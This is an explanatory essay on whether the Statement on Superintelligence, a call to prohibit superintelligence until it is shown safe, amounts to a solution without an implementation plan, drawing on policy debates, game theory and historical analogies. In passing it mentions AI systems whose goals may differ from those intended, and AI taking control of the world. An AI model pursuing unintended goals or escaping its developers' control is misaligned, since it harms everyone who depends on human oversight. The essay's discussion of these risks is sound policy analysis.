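# Whether a general solution to AI risk counts as a solution without an implementation plan

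## What is in dispute when someone says there is a solution

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 30-word open letter, on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the prohibition to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

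Many people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic also think the problem has an answer, which is often simply not to build superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. The letter is a prominent example. Critics reply that this solves nothing until someone has said who would do what. The disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what a person claims by saying there is a solution.

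The open letter has an unusually mixed list of signatories. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and five Nobel laureates among the first signatories. It also lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. By late July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. In a poll the institute released with the letter, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

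According to its preamble, the letter is meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The letter's 30 words fit that modest purpose. The text does not specify which government would impose the prohibition or under what law, how anyone would find out that a developer had broken it, or who would judge that a scientific consensus exists.

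Readers filled these gaps differently. Nolan (2025), writing in Fortune, described the letter as a call on the leading AI labs to halt (*Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told CBS News that he hopes to stigmatize the race "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in" (*Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the letter, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

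### Four meanings of "solution"

The word covers at least four different things. A village with fast traffic outside its school is enough to tell them apart.

A resident who says "there must be some way to slow these cars down" is claiming that some course of action would solve the problem, without saying which. This is an *existence claim*. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement, made one about AI. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him as writing that "agreement is possible" between the United States and China once both recognize existential stakes. Harris's evidence was that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That is some reason to think the two governments could also find a deal on superintelligence, but it doesn't show what the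 deal would be.

If the parish council now votes that cars should pass the school at no more than 20 miles an hour, it has made a *statement of aim*, meaning that its members have agreed on an outcome but not on how to reach it. The Statement on Superintelligence is also a statement of aim. It contains no claim that a solution exists, since a person could sign it while believing that nobody will ever learn to build superintelligence safely, or that no government will ever enforce the prohibition.

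An *implementation plan* says who does what and when, why they would comply, how anyone checks that they have, and what happens if a step fails. In the village, the plan is that the county lays two speed humps during the August holidays. Drivers slow down because the humps damage speeding cars, a roadside counter logs speeds for three months, and the council pays for a camera if the average stays above 20. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce bans on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher acknowledges that compliance would be hard to check. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040.

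Some cases fall in between. Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 for a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill proposes a law to achieve an aim, but its aim differs from that of the Statement's signatories, who want a prohibition that can end.

A *demonstrated solution* is a plan whose critical steps someone has shown to work, to a stated standard of evidence. The council might decide that 19 cars in 20 must keep to the limit, lay temporary humps for a month, and then check the counter. Nobody has a demonstrated solution for superintelligence. Hardin's announcement cites leading experts who warn that we do not know how to control such a system. Tegmark roughly described what a demonstration would require in a debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Before a company may start building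 a nuclear reactor, he said, it has to show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. A developer of very powerful AI would likewise have to convince independent experts that it could keep the system under control.

People often assert one of these four things while their listeners hear another. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, took the Statement to be a proposal for a statute. He objected in the debate that a statute would have to define superintelligence, and that any definition would cover systems people want. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence, only the harms that a developer must show its system will not cause. Ball replied that this was no longer a ban but "a kind of licensing regime", and Tegmark agreed that he had other industries' rules in mind. Ball had therefore objected to a plan that the Statement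 did not contain and that Tegmark did not propose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had already written that the Statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal", as thezvi records.

Sympathizers make the same mistake. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* is about a different one-sentence statement, circulated among AI safety researchers. Some who shared the view declined to sign, and one of their objections was that the statement included no clear mechanism for lifting the ban. That would be a fair objection to a plan, but it is an odd one here because the statement only sets out an aim.

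The opposite error is to treat a popular aim as most of a plan. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, seems aware of this error. When world leaders at the United Nations called in September 2026 for restraint in the race to superintelligence, he welcomed the calls and added that the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

### Why a shared aim can fail

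If nobody builds superintelligence, it can't harm anyone. But no developer can bring about that outcome alone, because each decides only for itself. This is a coordination problem, because each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, and so all of them can end up worse off than they need to be.

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race. Each cell below lists the outcome's value to A, then its value to B. The numbers are illustrative. The first table is a *stag hunt*, named after the story of two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

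| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to pause, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so A should pause. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing, so A should race. The same holds for B. If both pause or both race, neither developer gains by changing its choice alone, so game theorists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Once both are in the same shop, neither has a reason to leave without the other, even if one of them likes the other shop better.

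Both developers prefer the joint pause, but they can end up racing. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. On average, pausing is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Pausing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. With these payoffs, a developer who thinks the other is only slightly more likely than not to pause should race.

The *prisoner's dilemma* differs in one number. Racing alone now pays 5 instead of 3.

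| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A should race either way, and so should B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives each of them 2 when they could have had 4 if both had paused. Trust does not help, because a developer who is certain that the other will pause still gains 1 by racing.

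A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that no party gains by breaking while the others keep it. Suppose A and B promise each other to pause. In the stag hunt, a developer who breaks the promise drops from 4 to 3, so no outside enforcement is necessary. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer rises from 4 to 5, so something outside the agreement has to remove the gain. A penalty of 2 on racing alone would reduce the 5 to 3, making the second table the same as the first. But the penalty works only if someone detects the race. If inspectors catch a lone racer half the time, the expected penalty is 1, so racing alone is again worth as much as pausing together and the developer has no reason to prefer the pause. This is why treaty proposals give attention to *verification*, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

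Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The stag hunt shows why the repetition matters. Suppose both developers have the payoffs in the first table, but A suspects that racing alone is worth 5 to B. Then A expects B to race, and races too. Telling A the truth about B may not be enough, because A may know that B suspects the same of A and will race in self-defense. A public declaration can remove these doubts in a way that private assurances cannot, because everyone who reads it can see that the others are reading it.

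Even so, both developers racing remains an equilibrium of the stag hunt when the payoffs are common knowledge. To pause, each developer also needs grounds to expect that the other will. Most of the people who signed the Statement are not A or B. Tegmark told CBS News that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers and had not expected them to sign. The Statement could make opposition among experts, public figures and voters common knowledge. That may matter in another game, in which people decide whether to speak up. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* calls this game a stag hunt too, and suggests that hesitant people could pledge to sign once a given number of their peers had done so.

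Researchers disagree about whether the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The case for racing, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects, assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue from the racers' own premises that it is a stag hunt. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat a superpower would threaten the winner too, and even a controlled system could destroy the winner's democracy from within. Informed states that put survival first would therefore prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. This argument is strong against anyone who holds those premises, but weaker against a company that expects a commercial lead and thinks the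 danger is small.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states compete, one of them ahead, and the game they are playing depends on how large each believes the cost of losing control to be. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both states regard catastrophe as bad enough compared with the prize, both pause without needing to trust each other. When they regard it as a lesser evil than losing, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. Between these extremes, the states may face something like the stag hunt, or a game that neither table above can represent, where the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to catch up. If governments believed a warning about losing control, it could move them from one game to another, even without a treaty. The paper, which Aguirre co-wrote, is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues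 concede that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited".

People who agree about the danger of AI still draw different conclusions about general solutions. Some hold that a solution without an implementation plan is not yet a solution, because the unsolved part is who would act and why they would comply. Others hold that agreement on the aim has to come first, because nobody works out the details of a prohibition before knowing that enough people want one. A third group holds that anyone who claims to have a solution must demonstrate it before others rely on it. They disagree about whether anyone can know that a solution exists before finding it, whether agreement by itself changes what people do, and what a detailed plan adds.

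## The case that a solution without a plan is not yet a solution

The demand for a plan is older than the Statement on Superintelligence. At the 2007 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, a speaker called for democratic, multinational development of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, asked what "democratic" meant. He described this that September in a short essay, "Applause Lights".

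Yudkowsky put two cases to the speaker. In one, a group of democratic countries develops AI together amid ordinary politicking, so some interest groups get more than their share and others lose out. In the other, rebel programmers build an AI in a basement and tell it to poll everyone in the world and do what the majority wants. Yudkowsky asked which was more democratic and whether the speaker would feel safe with either. The speaker answered that the first case sounded like a magazine editorial and the second like a Hollywood film. As Yudkowsky told it, he then asked what process the speaker had in mind, and the speaker named the Human Genome Project, an international research effort. When Yudkowsky asked how interest groups would resolve their conflicts in a structure like that, the speaker said he didn't know.

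Yudkowsky objected that democracy is a way of settling conflicts between groups that want different policies. If everybody wanted the same policy, democracy would be unnecessary. Settling those conflicts requires some mechanism, such as a majority vote or an elected legislature, so a person who calls for a democratic solution without a mechanism in mind has left out what would make it democratic. Yudkowsky called this an *applause light*, a statement that wins approval but conveys no information about what to do.

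### The reversal test

The essay also gives a test for applause lights, which is to reverse a statement and ask whether anyone would assert the result. Yudkowsky's example was the statement that we need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI. Hardly anyone would say that we should not balance them, so the original probably conveys no new information. He allowed that such a sentence can still be useful for introducing a topic or a specific proposal, but if no specifics follow, it is probably an applause light.

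Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, supported the Statement with a comment that fails the test. As thezvi quotes him, we won't realize AI's potential to improve human life "if we don't account for the risks". Almost nobody in this debate believes the reverse, that we can have the benefits while ignoring the risks. Dean Ball, the Statement's best-known critic, worked in the White House on rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, so that nobody could buy the parts of a pathogen. He could agree with Beyer's comment and still reject the prohibition Beyer was supporting.

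The Statement itself passes this test: we learn something about people who sign it, because others hold a view close to its reverse. Max Tegmark gave the reversed version in his opening remarks in the debate that Shapira published. It says that companies should be allowed to build superintelligence even if there is no consensus that anyone can control it, or that people want it. Ball said in the same debate that developers should be able to release new technology as long as they are not reckless or grossly negligent. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 5% of Americans supported the status quo.

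But while the reversal test can show that a statement is empty, passing it doesn't make a statement a solution. "Cars should pass the school at no more than 20 miles an hour" passes the test too, because some drivers would object, but the county still doesn't know what to build.

Other statements are empty because they refer to something nobody has made yet. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, examines the sentence "AIs should follow the law". The law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so for now the sentence is like saying that cows should follow the law. LawAI raises this difficulty about its own proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders. The proposal has no content until somebody decides which duties apply to an AI agent.

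Some evidence suggests that people who wanted an AI ban had not worked out what it would involve. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger TsviBT describes asking that question of between five and ten people, some of whom knew about policy and had thought about ways to reduce the risk from AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match humans across cognitive tasks). All of them said they had not thought about the question. TsviBT's explanation was that nobody saw it as pressing because a ban had no political support. These were a handful of acquaintances, not a survey sample, and several groups have drafted proposals since then.

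### What the speaker had said

The speaker in Yudkowsky's story was the futurist Jamais Cascio, who replied in the comments under the essay. He objected that Yudkowsky had left out what he said after "I don't know", which was that the problem was unsolved but important, and that people needed to figure out how to address it. He had also called both of Yudkowsky's cases caricatures and said that the messy process in the first would have some critical benefits. He had not been looking for applause, since he was arguing against the AI community's image of itself as heroic rebel nerds and expected a semi-hostile response.

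Yudkowsky acknowledged that the event had not happened exactly as he remembered it. Cascio had brought up the Human Genome Project without being asked for an example.

This weakens the story as an example of emptiness. Cascio had stated an aim and said openly that the means were missing, which is different from claiming to have a solution. Some people in his audience also believed the reverse of his proposal, and whether a sentence is an applause light depends partly on who is listening. Yudkowsky's question about how groups would settle their conflicts was still a good one, and Cascio had agreed that he couldn't answer it.

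### One aim, several policies

Ball objects to the Statement because he thinks it could turn into several quite different policies, some of them dangerous. A person who endorses the aim therefore doesn't know which policy they are endorsing. This objection doesn't depend on the Statement being empty.

The first difficulty is defining superintelligence in a statute. Ball asked Tegmark to imagine a system that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, speeds up many sciences, including AI research, and is better than any human at coding and legal reasoning. Ball expects such a system by roughly 2030 and thinks it could exist without the dangers that worry Tegmark. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superintelligent in a narrow way. The Statement's preamble rules AlphaFold out because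 AlphaFold does only one kind of task. The system Ball expects by 2030 is a much closer case, and a legislature would have to decide whether it counts as superintelligence.

Ball met this problem in government when he helped write America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. He told Tegmark this was partly because so many people wrote it that they could not easily settle what the words meant.

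In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernández argues that a ban cannot work if it defines what it forbids by its result, for example as any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the only test is whether extinction happens, nobody can apply the rule until it does, and then nobody is left to enforce it. Hernández wants the law to set precise thresholds for the dangerous steps that come before the harm, as nuclear treaties did. She expects companies to find ways around anything vaguer.

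But thresholds raise Ball's problem again. A law that applies early enough has to pick out systems by something an inspector can measure beforehand, such as the computing used to train them, and some of the systems it covers will be harmless. Tegmark's version, modelled on other industries' safety rules, applies before the harm, but somebody must still decide what would satisfy the independent experts.

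Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, chose the threshold approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Their draft treaty is meant to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. A company could keep using such a model but could not train another at the same scale.

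Hardin, by contrast, writes in the Future of Life Institute's announcement that the signatories are calling for controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". The table compares these and other readings of the same 30 words.

| Whose reading | What the prohibition would cover | Effect on AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Hardin | The race towards smarter-than-human AI designed to replace people | No general slowdown, and work on controllable tools continues |
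| thezvi | Any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about | Little or none for several years, if the Statement's critics are right that superintelligence is not close |
| Tegmark, in Shapira | Release of a powerful system before independent experts accept the case that it is safe | Companies need approval first |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some AI research | Progress at the frontier stops |
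| Ball, in Shapira | Roughly, the model after next, except for an approved group | One model generation continues, then research moves to a monopoly |

Ball opposes the Statement and may read it uncharitably, but the other readings come from its supporters and still range from no slowdown to a halt. When the blogger Scott Alexander defended the Statement and described how he thought a prohibition might work, Ball replied that this sounded like "an entirely different policy outcome" from the one he thought the text suggested.

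The signatories also want the prohibition for different reasons. Tegmark said that the retired admiral Mike Mullen mainly saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. These people could easily disagree about when to lift the ban. If engineers showed that they could control a superintelligence, that would address Mullen's main concern but not the others'.

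Ball made a similar point about who would decide. If the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not worry, because he expects that it would unanimously approve a useful future model. But if a panel with union representatives had to vote on whether the same model might eliminate jobs, it might block the model. Tegmark agreed that this could happen.

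### Who may do the research

Ball's most serious objection is to the condition for ending the prohibition. He doesn't think scientists can find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it. They would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. If the law forbids that, either nobody does the research and the ban never ends, or the law makes an exception for an approved group. That group then has a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, or is a cartel if several governments run it.

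Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* (2025) quotes Ball's conclusion that this is "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Governments already have armies and police forces. In the debate he said he most fears an outcome in which a small group uses its control of a tool of violence to rule over a middle class that lives off legal privileges and a large underclass with very little power over its own life. He thinks many forms of regulation, including licensing, make that outcome substantially more likely.

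Ball saw the Statement's safety condition as its most dangerous part. According to thezvi, he said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had called for a permanent ban, which needs no approved group because nobody has to establish that superintelligence is safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition to make the Statement more acceptable to people like Ball.

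Signatories have replied that a prohibition need not lead to a monopoly. If it could, whether someone should refuse to endorse the aim depends on how bad the monopoly would be, how likely it is, and how bad things will be without a prohibition. Count the present course as 0. Let *G* be the gain from a good version of the prohibition, *B* the loss from a bad version, and *q* the probability of getting the bad one. Supporting the aim is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qB*, or equivalently, if *q* is less than *G*/(*G* + *B*).

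If the possible gain is nine times the possible loss, it makes sense to support the aim unless the bad version is more than 90% likely. If the loss is nine times the gain, it makes sense only if the bad version is less than 10% likely. Ball put the chance of AI taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, so for him a prohibition offers little benefit and could do a great deal of harm. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without government regulation, so for him almost any version is an improvement.

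So people don't always need to know which policy they will get before they endorse an aim, but they do need to know enough about the range of policies to compare it with doing nothing. Ball's argument is weaker against people who already think AI could be catastrophic, because they have more to gain from a prohibition. It regains its force if they also think a monopoly on superintelligence could be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarianism, though they believe the current course carries more.

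### Writing out what happens next

Suppose the parish council has agreed on what counts as speeding and has chosen speed humps. Before the work begins, a councillor writes out how an ordinary Monday morning in September would go with the humps in place. The cars on School Lane slow down, but the drivers are still late for work, and a parallel road without humps runs past the playground. By the second week, the fast traffic has moved to that road. Everything said in the council meeting was true, but nobody had asked what the drivers would do next.

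The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) recommends this method for AI. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, and was about to write a scenario of what the US government should do. It argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write down a plausible course of events in which they make the world better. Scenario scrutiny tests a single proposal in this way, whereas the related practice of scenario planning explores many possible futures to prepare for them.

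The AI Futures Project lists six weaknesses that a written scenario can expose. One is the applause light, for which it again gives the example of a call for democratic, multinational development of AGI. It claims only that some such calls are empty, and that a person who tries to write the scenario will discover whether theirs is.

A general solution can also rest on a bad analogy. For example, the proposal that governments retrain people whose jobs AI takes assumes that AI will create new kinds of work, as past automation did. If AI can do all knowledge work, the displaced workers will have to move into manual jobs or into jobs where customers want a human. A writer who has to work out whether there are enough of those jobs, and how long automated researchers will take to solve robotics, may find that AI can also do the jobs for which the government is retraining people.

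A proposal can also be incomplete because nobody has thought through its consequences. The AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the plan to beat China to AGI. If the United States wins, and China declares an emergency and catches up in a year, what does the United States do with that year? It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth. The plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which of these very different policies to follow.

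For a prohibition, the most important weakness is an optimistic assumption about what people will do. The AI Futures Project suggests asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor in the story is following its incentives. If two countries in a scenario agree to stop, and each could gain by secretly continuing, the writer has to explain why neither does. A mutual pause is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, and even in the stag hunt the writer has to explain how the pause began.

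A commenter on the post objected that governments don't reliably follow their incentives, citing President Trump's tariffs and export controls. This is a fair warning against treating countries as perfectly rational. The AI Futures Project had partly allowed for it in a footnote, where it accepts that actors may be ignorant or fail to coordinate, provided the writer makes the reason explicit. The project also runs tabletop exercises in which each participant pursues one actor's goals, which makes it harder for an author to forget that somebody has a reason to cheat. It also recommends "what if" questions, such as what happens if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

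Writing a scenario can also reveal that one part of a proposal contradicts another, as the AI Futures Project found in its own work. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing the story, the team realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop this technology, and they also changed their view of what governments should do now. This is the best evidence in the post because it is a specific mistake that the team found by using the method. The other examples are simplified proposals that the team wrote as illustrations.

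Finally, a proposal can miss the important part of the problem. The AI Futures Project takes a proposal to make AI companies legally liable for harm and tests it against the scenario in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has a system that makes its research 50 times faster, but it isn't sure the system has the goals it intended. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using the system, it may lose control of it, and if it shuts the system down, it loses its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't settle this choice. Ball, who prefers to rely on liability for most harms, conceded to Tegmark that it "does not help you" if everybody is dead. Tegmark got that concession by asking who the company would pay, so a direct question can sometimes expose the same gap as a written scenario.

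Supporters of liability can reply that they have in mind a different future, in which the main danger is criminals who misuse AI. Courts and companies would still exist after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages may make companies careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply, because the two sides can then argue about which future is more likely. It also accepts that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. The advocate of such a policy should find a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the story to reach it.

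### What a written scenario can't establish

The AI Futures Project argues that a serious proposal needs a plausible scenario, but that having one does not make the proposal good. It compares the scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits, along with cost estimates and structural calculations, when it bids for a contract. A client can reasonably refuse bids without a blueprint, since a blueprint makes an unrealistic plan easier to spot, but receiving one does not oblige the client to hire the firm.

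This is a moderate position. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and that writing scenarios is most useful for "grand plan" proposals. By that standard, someone who says that the world can avoid disaster by not building superintelligence should explain, in at least a page, how that would happen. Someone who says only that the world should not build it, without claiming to know how to prevent it, does not need to provide a plan.

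The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios have drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details that don't matter, because a story follows one path and does not show which parts the author is sure of. It would be awkward to write in a story that the United States nationalizes AGI "with 38% probability". Footnotes and supplements help, but they make the document longer, which is another drawback. A busy official can read a list of principles at a glance but may never finish a scenario, so the project recommends providing the list as well.

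Writing a detailed scenario can also distort the author's judgment. The author may feel more confident while still being confused about the parts they skipped, and the detail can make the story seem more likely than it is. Outside reviewers can find some of the gaps. The project thinks the biggest risk is that authors become too attached to one scenario, since even their best guess about the future may be unlikely. A prohibition that works only if China is two months behind is a poor plan if China turns out to be two years behind, or ahead. The project therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other plausible futures, and it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions.

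## The case that agreement on the aim comes first

When Dean Ball attacked the Statement in October 2025, its supporters replied that it didn't need a plan yet, because people usually agree that something should stop before they work out how to stop it.

According to thezvi, Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent because they create common knowledge that people care about a problem, and specific plans can come afterwards. He used the abolition of slavery as an analogy. He also asked why the kind of prohibition that Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Max Tegmark argued by analogy that people were right to say "we should ban child labour" before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

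Daniel Kokotajlo called the Statement "basically common sense" and said much work remained. He also recalled people at OpenAI saying they needed to sell the public on AGI, or the public would get angry and not let them build it. If AI companies think this way, public opposition can constrain them before any legislature acts. But this is one former employee's memory, and a company that fears public opinion may spend more on advertising and keep building.

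Ball said that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi and signed the Statement, answered that without a prohibition, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, and that this doesn't feel like a nice policy to sign either. Ball seemed to allow only two options, a race or a global organization with unchecked power. Mowshowitz thinks there are others, and that people can't look for them if rejecting the race requires endorsing the organization.

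Mowshowitz is right that rejecting one option does not commit a person to another. A resident can object to fast cars outside the school without wanting to close the road. But if closing the road is the only thing that works, the resident will have to choose between fast cars and a closed road. Mowshowitz defends people who sign the Statement, but he leaves open whether a third option exists.

### What details cost

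Mowshowitz also has a practical reason to prefer a general statement, based on two earlier letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the second letter, as did Mowshowitz, who had declined to sign the first. He believes the pause letter weakened the later one, because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause.

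Details can also divide a coalition. Suppose a law requires five contested decisions, such as who inspects the data centres and who may do safety research, and each decision loses a tenth of the remaining supporters. About 59% (0.9⁵) of the original supporters would be left. If 64% of the public supported the aim, as in the institute's poll, only 38% would support the law. These losses are invented, but they show how a campaign that starts with the details could lose its majority before anyone found out that most people supported the aim. Ball could use the same calculation to argue that if no version of the law would keep a majority, the 64% is a weaker mandate than it looks.

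There is some evidence that people will not do the drafting until the aim is popular. TsviBT found that acquaintances had not thought about what an AGI ban would involve, and blamed a lack of political support. Critics can cite those conversations to show that the demand was empty, but Alexander could reply that they show why somebody had to make it popular first.

Ball said Alexander's comparison with slavery "makes sense, I suppose", but abolitionists wanted slavery to end for good, and he objected to the Statement's "until proven safe" condition. He told Tegmark that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that the two of them disagreed about the nature of intelligence. He preferred practical, incremental work. Mowshowitz also favoured such work but did not expect it to be enough. He doubted that ease of implementation mattered, since the principle is the same in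 both cases.

Ease of implementation does affect the order in which people do things. If everyone expects lawyers can draft a workable law, campaigners lose little by leaving the drafting until later. But if the main objection is that no workable law exists, putting off the drafting also puts off the argument. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast host who puts the chance of doom at 1% or more sided with Ball on this point. The Statement's defenders kept comparing their proposal to a drug regulator, which the host disliked, and the host took this as a sign that the Statement would be hard to turn into effective policy.

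### What abolitionists had specified

In Alexander's analogy, the aim came first and the details later, as they did in Pennsylvania. Four settlers in Germantown signed a protest against slavery in 1688 that appealed to the golden rule and proposed no law. Pennsylvania passed its detailed Gradual Abolition Act 92 years later, in 1780. Children born to enslaved mothers after it passed would be free at 28. Owners had to register the people they already held, and anyone they failed to register became free. This gave owners a strong reason to report, which built a form of verification into the law.

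British campaigners were specific much earlier. The committee formed in London in 1787 opposed slavery, but it decided to campaign only against the slave trade. Thomas Clarkson, one of its founders, explained in his 1808 history of the campaign that the committee chose this target partly because Parliament clearly had the power to regulate trade, but its power over the colonies' internal affairs was in doubt.

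Agreement on ending the British slave trade didn't settle when to end it or how to punish traders who continued. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the trade "gradually" and then chose 1796 as the date, but the House of Lords stalled, and the trade stayed legal until 1807. The 1807 act set a fine of £100 for each enslaved person found on a ship. Some traders could make enough money to risk the fine, so in 1811 Parliament made slave trading a felony.

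When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and made most of the freed people work for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. Many abolitionists had opposed both terms. This supports Ball's warning that people who endorse an aim may get a policy they dislike. It also supports Alexander's view, because hardly any abolitionist would have preferred to keep slavery, and the bad policy could be improved. Campaigners turned against apprenticeship, and it ended early, in 1838.

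The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in the same year as the British act, comes closest to a movement with an aim and no plan. It demanded immediate emancipation, but conceded in its founding declaration that Congress had no right to interfere with slavery in the slave states, where most enslaved people lived. It also rejected violence, and hoped to persuade the slaveholders. Slavery in the United States ended in 1865 after a civil war, through a constitutional amendment. The society had helped make slavery a national issue, but its aim was achieved by means its founders had ruled out.

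Some readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book wanted it to ask only for policies inside the Overton window, the range that politicians can support without seeming extreme. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz replied that this makes sense only if those policies would substantially reduce the danger. He added that many major social changes began with demands outside the window, citing abolition as a good change and communism and fascism as bad ones. All three took hold, so the examples show that such demands can work but not how often they fail.

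Time is the biggest difference between abolition and superintelligence. The British campaign took 46 years from the first committee to the 1833 act, and it could recover from a lost vote, though the people who remained enslaved suffered terribly. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if somebody built it under present conditions. If he is right, campaigners may have a few years to turn the aim into an enforceable law, and they can't correct the law's penalty afterwards.

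### What child labour reformers had specified

Tegmark's example fits his argument less well, because reformers were writing definitions from early on. In 1819 Parliament banned children under nine from working in cotton mills and limited older children to 12 hours a day. The law relied on local magistrates and had little effect. Parliament passed a broader act in 1833 and appointed four inspectors to enforce it. But England did not register births nationally until 1837, so doctors had to certify a child's age from strength and appearance. Because "child" was hard to apply even after the law had defined it, we should hesitate to call this an easy case.

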